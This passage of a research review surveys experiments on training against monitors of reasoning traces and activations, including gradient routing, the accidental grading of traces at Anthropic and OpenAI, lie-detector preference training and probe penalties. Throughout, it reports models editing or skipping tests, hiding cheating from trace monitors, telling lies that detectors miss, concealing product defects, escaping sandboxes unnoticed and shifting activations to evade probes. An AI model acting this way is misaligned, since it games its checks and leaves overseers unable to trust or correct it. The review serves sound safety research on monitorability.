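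When Ward and colleagues subtracted a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the test but, on about 26% of attempts, removed the check that it had used each number only once. The size of the penalty made little difference, as the formula for λ predicts when the undetected cheating scores zero. With routing, the model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts during training, but it hardly cheated at all after Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When they deleted an adapter without having routed anything, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

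They suggest three possible reasons why routing also reduced the cheating that the monitor missed. The first is that a model already earning full reward by detectable cheating gains nothing from finding another method, and in this experiment the undetected methods never became common. But in some smaller environments the model kept using undetected methods throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still removed much of the cheating. In those cases, the forget adapter may already have made undetected cheating likely, leaving less for the retain adapter to learn, or it may have absorbed the relevant features. The evidence for these last two explanations is limited.

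A test without reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Qwen3-32B was trained on recorded coding attempts, half of which contained reward hacking, with only a fifth of the hacks labelled. When a prompt then told the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained only on honest attempts. Without that prompt, most methods had low cheating rates and routing had no clear advantage.

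Routing can also fail, because open cheating keeps its full reward and can displace honest work. In the three-behaviour example with no penalty, honesty would fall from 60% to under 3% after ten units of training, leaving few honest attempts for the retain adapter to learn from. Ward and colleagues saw this in some settings. They countered it by also training the model with the forget adapter switched off, either on tasks that offered no way to cheat or with a penalty for flagged attempts. Without this extra training, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six small environments.

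The experiments used environments where a penalty was known to produce undetected cheating, and monitors with simple blind spots, so the results don't show how often routing would beat a penalty in ordinary training. A developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

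## What happens when the reasoning trace is graded?

In the example with three behaviours, a penalty first made the agent more honest and then led it to conceal its cheating. OpenAI researchers saw much the same sequence in 2025 when they penalised a language model for what it wrote in its reasoning trace. A monitor scores only the text of the trace, so the penalty works entirely through the behaviour term.

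### A monitor in the reward

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how one of OpenAI's most advanced models behaved while training on coding tasks. The model had to add features to a code repository so that all the tests passed. It found two shortcuts that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them.

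The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, given a simple prompt to look for cheating. One version saw only the agent's actions, such as its edits and final output, and the other also saw the trace. A text search could find both shortcuts afterwards, so the researchers could calculate each monitor's recall, the share of cheating attempts it caught.

| The monitor sees | Recall, ending early | Recall, skipping tests | Recall, both |
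|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The trace helped so much because the agent often stated its plan openly. These were crude shortcuts, though, so recall on them is weak evidence of recall on subtler ones. Baker and colleagues report rarely finding cheating that the monitor had missed, but they hadn't looked for it systematically.

For the main experiment, they trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. The model could edit the tests, though they instructed it not to in the prompt. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This criterion misses other kinds of cheating, such as hard-coded answers. The monitor now read only the trace.

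When the reward depended only on the tests, the agent soon learned to rewrite them, and this was explicit in its trace. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost all of its cheating. A second agent received the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. Throughout training, this agent wrote more genuine solutions than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. In one typical attempt, it considered several plausible fixes for the code and then changed a test to always pass.

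The penalty did reduce cheating, so someone who cared only about the agent's behaviour might prefer the second agent. But that agent still cheated, and the researchers could tell how much only because they had built tasks where they could measure cheating without the trace. In ordinary training, it would have seemed to have stopped cheating.

They also compared the penalty with using the same monitor as a filter, where the finished agent makes up to 32 attempts and the developer keeps the first one that passes. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions than the filtered one and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, its cheating rose quickly while the filtered agent's stayed low. By halfway through, however, the filtered agent often failed to produce any attempt that passed. A developer who could measure cheating directly could stop training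 before the concealment began and keep the early gains, but developers can rarely do this.

Concealment was fairly easy in this experiment. Editing a test takes no planning, so the agent could do it without mentioning it in the trace. A monitor that also saw the edits might well have noticed. An agent may have to work out more complicated cheating in writing, but Baker and colleagues expect models to need to write out their reasoning less as they become more capable.

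Baker and colleagues also describe a weaker kind of pressure. OpenAI used the monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks. If developers repair only the faults that the monitor reveals, the agent can still take shortcuts that it doesn't mention in its trace, and training could gradually reinforce them. They had seen no evidence of this, but the example shows that a trace can affect training without being part of the reward.

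### Results on open models

Outside researchers couldn't check this result directly because it came from OpenAI's internal models and training tasks. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduced it on open models in two environments. One contained basic programming problems that the model could solve honestly. In the other, called Largest Island, only cheating earned the reward. In both, models trained on a combined task and monitor reward learned to write harmless-looking traces while still cheating. Probes on the activations still detected the cheating with high recall, but no one had trained the models against those probes.

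*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, tracks the change step by step in a similar programming environment. The researchers showed their agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, two tests for each problem and hid a third to detect programs written only to pass the first two. When the reward included the monitor's judgment, the agent cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. The researchers had first trained the agent on some examples of cheating to make it explore both cheating and honest solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover cheating on its own.

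In two other environments, the traces became misleading even when the reward ignored them. In one, the agent had to solve hard mathematics problems, but the checker wrongly accepted any negative number. In the other, it had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, but the reward checked only whether the translation compiled, so an empty statement was enough. The agent wrote what looked like a real attempt at the task, then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. Including the monitor in the reward made the traces more misleading.

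A likely reason is that the cheating answer doesn't depend on the reasoning before it. Once the agent has learned that any negative number works, it gets the same reward whatever the trace contains, so nothing keeps the answer connected to the reasoning.

A comparison by Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), may be a related case. They told models about faults in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit the faults, but the models learned to do so anyway. When a model trained with a KL penalty cheated, its traces didn't match its output, unlike those of a model trained without the penalty. Perhaps the penalty kept the traces close to the harmless text of the starting model while the reward changed the answers. There was only one run of each kind, but the comparison suggests that a KL penalty may sometimes encourage misleading traces, even though it can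 also limit how far an agent moves towards concealed cheating.

### Grading only the answer

A penalty on the answer can change the trace, even if a developer grades only the answer to protect the trace. This is because training reinforces a trace based on the answer that follows it, and the model uses the same weights to generate both.

*Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* reports the size of this effect in three environments. In each, the model received a reward for completing a task and a penalty if its answer contained or mentioned something it normally relied on to complete the task.

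| Task | What the penalty targeted | What happened to the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B submits an answer through a script that also contains the correct answer | Mentioning the checking script, or having read it | The model nearly always submitted the correct answer, but mentioned reading it less often |
| Qwen3-4B answers questions whose correct answer is random but given in a hint | Mentioning the hint | The model went on using the hint but mentioned it much less often |
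| Qwen-14B factors the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared from the trace |

In the first two tasks, the model could succeed reliably only by using the script or the hint, so a trace that left this out concealed how the model had found the answer.

In the third case, a commenter pointed out that a model that has stopped writing out the expanded derivative may also have stopped using it. The researchers agreed that this was a large change in how the model reasoned rather than obfuscation, and clarified the paper.

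They tested both of their remedies (using separate models for the trace and the answer, and giving the trace no credit for avoiding the penalty), averaging each result over ten runs. In the script task, the two together eliminated the effect and kept the reward high. In the factoring task, they restored most of the missing derivatives without changing the reward. In the hint task, however, each remedy alone kept the traces informative but lowered the reward, and the two together brought the reward close to zero, so there is no reliable remedy yet.

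These models left out things they didn't need to write down. Reading an answer from a hint requires no written steps, unlike a long calculation. The researchers say their results are consistent with earlier work in which traces stayed informative when the model needed them to complete the task.

### Three kinds of reward

In other experiments, grading the trace had led to little or no obfuscation. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (2026), Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer an explanation for the difference. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the output and a part that depends only on the trace, then ask whether a truthful trace could earn both.

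Suppose the developer of the Roman numeral agent rewards traces written in capital letters. The agent can still write that it will special-case the tests. Kaufmann and colleagues call this reward orthogonal to the reward for passing the tests, and predict that it leaves monitorability unchanged. If the developer instead rewards correct reasoning about the subtraction rule, the agent is more likely to write a correct program, so the two rewards are aligned and the trace should become more useful. If the developer penalises any mention of special-casing while the agent still needs to special-case to pass the tests, the rewards are in conflict because no truthful trace can earn both.

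They tested these predictions on two tasks. In one, a monitor looked for signs that a model was planning to put a backdoor into code. In the other, the model had to track a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. A length penalty counted as conflicting in the coin task because it made the model abbreviate until a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking. A developer who penalizes length to save money could therefore make a trace harder to monitor without intending to.

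Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues think this may be why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation even where the reward favoured it.

The classification is easy to apply to capital letters but harder to apply to cheating. In the programming problems, an honest program also passes the tests, so a truthful trace could earn both rewards. The rewards therefore aren't in conflict by the definition, yet the agents still learned to conceal their cheating. The rewards conflict only for an agent that can't earn as much by honest work. To predict the outcome, a developer therefore has to know how much reward the agent would lose by being honest, the same gap that determined how large λ had to be. This gap will vary from task to task and change as the agent learns.

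Kaufmann and colleagues also assume that the trace starts out transparent and that the model does its important work there. These assumptions exclude cases like the hints, where the model does not need to write anything down.

### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Anwar and colleagues propose a reward that doesn't depend on what the trace contains. It pays for mutual information, a measure of how much the trace reveals about the answer beyond what the prompt already does. The training procedure has the model write 16 traces for each prompt. For an attempt with trace c and answer a, it computes

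log π(a | c) − log[(1/16) Σₖ π(a | cₖ)]

where cₖ runs over all 16 traces, including c. The first term measures how likely the answer is after its own trace, and the second measures how likely it is after a randomly chosen one.

Suppose the Roman numeral agent's program has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and almost 0 after the other 15. The average is then 0.05, and the score is ln(0.8/0.05) = ln 16 ≈ 2.8, the highest possible. If the same program were equally likely after all 16 traces, the score would be 0. A bland trace that could precede either a general program or a special-cased one will therefore earn little. (The actual reward also divides by the length of the answer and has an upper limit.)

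The researchers added this reward to the task and monitor rewards in their three environments. The agent gradually stopped cheating in the programming environment, never started in the mathematics environment, and cheated much less in the Lean environment but didn't stop. In the programming and mathematics environments, the monitor ended up about as accurate as it did when the reward used the true labels to favour traces that led it to the right verdict.

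The formula suggests one reason cheating fell. An agent that always gives the same cheating answer gets no information reward, even if it always admits to cheating, because the answer is equally likely after every trace. The reward therefore discourages answers that don't depend on the reasoning, but it also gives an agent that cheats the same way every time no reason to admit it.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the information reward could repair a trace that earlier training had damaged. They took an agent that had learned to fool the monitor and trained it with only this reward and a penalty for changing its answers too much. The monitor's accuracy rose to about 79%, where it had been before the original training. Cheating also fell, although the reward didn't target it.

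In another test, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to keep its reasoning short. A second model rated each trace's coverage from 0 to 1, based on whether the trace contained the reasoning needed to reproduce the answer.

| Model | Median length in tokens | Coverage | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 886 | 0.89 | 45% |
| After training for brevity | 256 | 0.74 | 46% |
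| Information reward, strong penalty for changed answers | 341 | 0.81 | 47% |
| Information reward, weak penalty for changed answers | 598 | 0.86 | 46% |

The information reward restored most of the coverage without lowering accuracy, but the traces became longer again. A developer would have to give up some of the reduction in length to get a readable trace.

The third test used a customer-support model that had learned, from training documents alone, to hide product defects from customers and to keep this out of its trace. It denied known defects in 76% of cases. After 200 steps of training on the information reward, it disclosed them every time, and the monitor's accuracy rose from 73% to 100%. The reward doesn't obviously explain why the model began disclosing defects, because a model that planned its lies openly would also have had informative traces. The original model had disclosed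 defects 99% of the time, so the training may have restored that behavior.

Mutual information also doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the trace. Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace must carry some information about the answer to help a monitor, but that this isn't enough. The information might concern something the monitor doesn't check for, or take a form it can't interpret. They consider the second problem minor for current models, which have little ability to hide messages in ordinary text.

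Bakker and Anwar's December 2026 post, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reports that the reward also helps models with undamaged traces, making their unsafe responses easier for monitors and probes to predict. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* supports the general approach with different rewards. Rewarding Qwen2.5 models only for correct answers raised their accuracy, but didn't reliably make the answers depend on the reasoning or make the reasoning sufficient to reach them. Adding rewards for these two properties achieved both at the same accuracy.

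Whether grading a trace leads to concealment depends a great deal on what the grade rewards. An agent penalized for admitting to cheating has an incentive to omit the admission, whereas rewarding a trace for predicting the answer encourages the agent to include more information.

### Anthropic's accidental grading

Developers have also graded traces by mistake. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the model's traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. That code sometimes included preference models, which score how good a response is. The error occurred only in graphical computer use, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

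Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but that the error may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing things down. When its researchers replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, which suggests that it wasn't hiding useful information in the exact wording. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the model's success rate with long traces was about 3.8%, up from about 0% for earlier models.

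Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview may be better than Opus 4.6 at controlling its reasoning trace, but that this ability is still low. The tests can't show whether the error caused the increase, because a more capable model might have improved anyway. Older models also had an influence, because Anthropic begins training each model on transcripts from earlier ones, and some of the earliest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces.

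*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes two incidents that came before this error. A separate error had exposed traces in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had exposed traces to oversight, apparently because it hadn't decided whether avoiding this was a priority.

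Redwood argues that the larger error would have been easy to find. If someone had inspected exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes, the chance of missing an error that affected 8% of episodes would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. For errors like that, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes.

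Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the post, thinks that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but doubts that these incidents are the main cause. He suspects that the models don't distinguish sharply between the trace and the answer, and sometimes think in the answer, where training can shape their reasoning. If so, this would be the effect of grading only answers throughout an entire training run.

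### OpenAI's accidental grading

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces out of training. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. During part of the training of several recent models, language models that helped set the rewards could read the traces. OpenAI discovered this when it ran a new system for detecting such errors on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

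OpenAI argued that the damage was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines two main lines of evidence for this. First, graders that could see the trace agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it, but had slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. Second, a score for how well a monitor could detect various behaviours stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

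Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence because it rules out a large, easily measured effect. But if two graders with different prompts were to disagree 3% of the time, the first test couldn't rule out that seeing the trace changed 1% of the grades. Even that might matter in a training run this large. If GPT-5.4 Thinking's training used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens.

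Redwood also describes a kind of damage that both tests would miss. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts, the model mentioned that it wanted power, and the grader marked down only those attempts. They would make up about 15 in every million attempts overall. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals but otherwise write the same traces, so the monitorability score wouldn't change.

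A monitor could probably still catch this model attempting something harmful, because the model would still have to plan the action in its trace. But OpenAI would have lost evidence that the model had a dangerous goal. Later models trained on its output might also learn not to mention such goals. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this sort.

OpenAI ran further experiments on how much grading it takes to change a trace. Various amounts of training did not change the properties it measured, which included how confident a trace sounds. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than the training of any released model. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties. How often a model mentions a rare and alarming goal may change at a different rate, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test that directly.

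Redwood says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models. That estimate depends partly on trusting OpenAI, which didn't publish the scale of the training or the evidence for some of its statements. Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this small amount of accidental grading, because training on answers and on the output of earlier models could easily have larger effects.

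### When nobody grades the trace

Traces can also become less useful without any grading. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that the ability to monitor models through their traces might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The situation still looked fairly good in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little control over what their traces contained.

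By November the outlook had worsened. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI studied two abilities that make monitoring harder: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling the content of the trace. The first improves with some changes to architecture, and as models get better at predicting text in pretraining, the initial stage when they learn from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong author draganover gathers more evidence for the link with pretraining.

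In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar changes in the models it tests before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the previous best model, the figure was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

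In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the agent could hide its cheating because editing a test took no planning. If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down, it may also be able to plan and hide more complicated cheating. A penalty on the trace would then reduce such a model's performance less, because it could leave more out of the trace and still do the task.

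Monitoring a model's actions can't fully replace monitoring its reasoning. The institute also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can access, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

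## What happens when activations are graded?

If models can do more reasoning without writing it down, developers may want to grade activations instead of the trace. A probe can sometimes detect a lie or a shortcut that the text doesn't reveal. Whether the probe still works after training depends partly on how training uses its score.

### Choosing between finished responses

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried to make a small Google model, Gemma-3-1B, less toxic. Because the ordinary chat version is rarely toxic, they used a version without alignment training and asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. Each probe used activations from one layer, averaged over the response. They fitted each probe to 500 responses that a separate text classifier had labelled as toxic or not.

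They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of finished responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the response with the highest score became the rejected one. For comparison, they also built pairs using the text classifier and the average of ten probes.

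The measure of detection was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic response scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Held-out probes were not used in training, and retrained probes were fitted from scratch to the finished model.

| Pairs chosen by | Toxicity rate | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
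|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three methods reduced the toxicity rate, which was 0.23 before training. The rates come from 100 prompts, so the classifier's advantage over one probe is only three responses. Surprisingly, toxicity was easier to detect after training on the probe's choices than after training on the classifier's. Wehner and Fritz suggest that, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, a model has to keep the features the probe uses.

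The difference may have another explanation. The classifier also supplied the labels for measuring AUC, so training on its choices may have removed the clearest cases of toxicity and left borderline ones, which are harder for any probe to separate. Wehner and Fritz ran each method with only one random seed and describe the results as noisy, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

The experiment is also a weak test of evasion. The probe scored the original model's activations before DPO began, so the model could gain only by writing text that the probe misjudged.

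### Adding the score to the loss

Wehner and Fritz also fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments, as a developer might with unfiltered text from social media. They added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss, so this time gradients passed through the probe, whose weights stayed fixed.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the toxicity rate from 0.22 to 0.38. With the penalty, the rate reached 0.35, whether training used one probe or rotated through ten. Making the penalty up to 1,000 times stronger didn't consistently help. A likely reason is that the penalty applied to the model's activations on the toxic comments, while the rest of the loss trained the model to predict those same comments. Shifting the activations would satisfy both the penalty and the rest of the loss without making the model less likely to write toxic text.

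The training probe had an AUC of 0.942 after training with one probe, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. Retrained probes did slightly better with the penalty (0.973) than without it (0.958). Wehner and Fritz think training lowered most scores but kept them in roughly the same order. AUC depends only on that order, so it can stay high even when a probe would miss many toxic responses at its old threshold. Choosing a new threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

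Toxicity is visible in a model's output, so a developer doesn't need a probe to find it. Wehner and Fritz also can't tell whether preference training removed the toxic representations or only the toxic words.

### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a case where a model is rewarded for fooling the probe. The dataset contains 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one conversation, the model's instructions mention that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply admits the problem and the deceptive one denies it.

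They fitted a lie detector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 5% of the data, then used it to label the rest. The labels imitate a reviewer who tends to prefer lies to the truth unless the detector flags them. An undetected lie is worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The reviewer prefers a reply worth x to one worth y with probability eˣ/(eˣ + eʸ), and so prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time.

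Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training on these labels. DPO trained the model on the existing pairs. GRPO had the model write eight new replies to each prompt, scored them with a reward model fitted to the labels, and reinforced those that scored above average. With GRPO, the model can therefore explore and find lies that aren't in the dataset.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector catches | Share of the trained model's replies that were lies |
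|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Models trained with GRPO lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors.

If the detector caught a random fraction t of lies, lying would be worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which is more than telling the truth is worth only when t is below one third. The GRPO model lied almost always when t was 57%, which suggests it had learned which lies the detector missed. Nearly all of its lies did score below the detector's threshold.

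The trained model achieved this through wording alone, because the detector read the original model's activations and the reward model read only text. With a very weak KL penalty, all its replies followed one template beginning "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

A stronger KL penalty prevented this. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of replies were undetected lies under a weak penalty, but the share of lies fell towards zero as the penalty increased. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught 91%. That detector flagged about 1% of honest replies, compared with 0.1% for the weaker one. Catching more than 99% of lies would have meant flagging over 10% of honest replies.

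A more accurate reward model made lying more common at a given detection rate, probably because it learned more precisely which lies went undetected. Larger models might make this worse, although lie detectors also become more accurate as models grow. In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, size had no clear effect.

Many of the evasive model's lies still scored well above honest replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, a strong KL penalty and a separate detector to check for evasion. They tested only one dataset, and they fitted the detector to the same kind of conversations that it later labelled.

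### Rewarding corrections

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to reward good conduct instead of penalising bad conduct. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to deal with hallucinations (false claims) in its long factual answers. Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Prasad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label claims and corrections, then fitted four probes to the labels. One probe located factual claims, and a second estimated whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. The other two probes scored retractions and corrections. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the text was readable and on topic, so gibberish that scored well on a probe would receive little reward.

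After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 points of this came from the trained model on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which reduced errors in the rest of the answer. The corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13. Even the original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations with the same detection and insertion. The main advantage of the probes was their cost, about $3,800 to score the first 300 steps compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini.

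The probes still worked after training. When the system used them to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections, it did equally well whether they read the trained model or the original. This shows that ordinary training didn't break the probes. But they had read a frozen copy of the original model during training, so it doesn't show that they would still work if training pushed the model to fool them. Prasad and colleagues describe the result, which comes from one training run, as only a first data point.

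Gemini also graded the final answers, so any consistent mistakes it makes could affect both the probes and the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

### Penalising the trained model's own activations

The closest independent test used a different method and found much less benefit for hallucination. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, with ten seeds per setting. In the main environment, the model could earn full reward on coding problems by overwriting the function that ran the tests. A probe read the activations of the model being trained, and a fixed amount was deducted from the reward when the probe's score exceeded a threshold. No gradient passed through the probe.

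In most runs, the model still learned to cheat, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems honestly than the original. At first they cheated in ways the probe already missed. Later, the activations themselves changed. Wong and colleagues measured this by running the probe on the same text in the trained and original models. The trained model scored 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

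This result bears on the dispute over whether withholding the gradient protects a probe. Wong and colleagues note that it contradicts earlier work and conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to make a model's activations evade a probe. Nanda, one of the three researchers, had said he would rather settle such questions by experiment.

They next fitted a probe to examples of cheating from three unmonitored training runs. When they repeated those runs with a penalty from this probe, the model never started cheating and the probe's scores didn't change. In seven runs with new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems, the penalty still suppressed cheating, but the probe's scores on the same text fell by 0.32. A model can therefore behave well after training even though the probe has become less reliable.

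A probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its usefulness. Simulated monitors that made random errors did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. With a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 3.5 before penalties and usually loses 3:

3.5 − 0.9 · 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 more if it passes, which happens about 35% of the time. The monitor wrongly penalises it 10% of the time:

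0.5 + 0.35 · 3 − 0.1 · 3 = 1.25

Honesty therefore earns more reward than cheating. But a real probe makes systematic errors, so a model can find ways of cheating that the probe catches far less than 90% of the time.

Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but tended to shift the activations further. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged attempts from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift, though models still cheated in ways the probe missed. Easier problems also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in 60% of runs on the easiest set and in all runs on the hardest. This fits the earlier point that a readout needs to do less when honest work earns nearly as much as cheating.

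In the hallucination environment, the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for detail as well as accuracy, so it could increase its reward by inventing facts. A simple probe penalty didn't reduce hallucination. Lowering the threshold, using easier prompts and dropping flagged attempts together reduced it by about 9%. The probe detected 68% of hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. The same changes worked much better in a medical environment that partly rewarded agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses, where they reduced sycophancy to about the level of a model trained without that reward.

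In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) fitted a probe that predicted with an AUC of 0.98 whether Qwen2.5-0.5B had solved an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained the model with the probe's score as its only reward. The score and the model's accuracy stayed close for about 30 steps, but by step 100 the average score was 0.99 and accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%. In a second run, every response imitated the style of careful reasoning, and most of the answers were wrong.

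Multiplying the probe's score by an exact checker's score prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1. But a developer who has an exact checker has less need for a probe. The probe was also useful without training against it, raising accuracy from 55% to 67% when used to choose among 16 attempts.

Other researchers have deliberately trained models to defeat activation monitors. Wehner and Fritz note that simple probes proved vulnerable, while some other designs held up better.

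### Changing activations without grading them

A developer who has found a direction linked to an unwanted trait can use it in training without rewarding or penalising any reading. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the direction from the activations on every pass through the network. If the unit vectors v₁ to vₖ are at right angles and span the unwanted directions, the method replaces the activations h with

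h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · vᵢ)vᵢ

While the method is in use, the network has to learn the task without these directions. The loss doesn't reward a low probe score, so the method avoids one incentive for concealment. The network might still learn the trait through the remaining directions.

The evidence is mixed. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, applied the method to backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. They found five internal features shared by several backdoors and reported that removing these features during training made backdoors much less successful. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested the method on a bias that training on a narrow topic leaves in a model's activations. The method reduced the bias modestly, but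 a substantial part remained.

Preventative steering does the opposite and adds the unwanted direction during training:

h′ = h + αe

Here e is the average difference between the model's activations when it is told to be evil and when it is told to be helpful, and α sets the strength. The added vector already pushes the model towards the trait, so the weights need to change less in that direction during training. The developer removes the vector after training.

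Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical advice made the model give misaligned answers to about 20% of general questions. Steering reduced this to 0.17%, and the average reduction across four such datasets was 97%. But in reinforcement learning, steering prevented a smaller model from improving. Its score on school maths problems rose from 66% to 91% with ordinary training, but stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% with strong steering. This may be because in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own attempts while the vector distorts its activations, whereas fine-tuning supplies the text.

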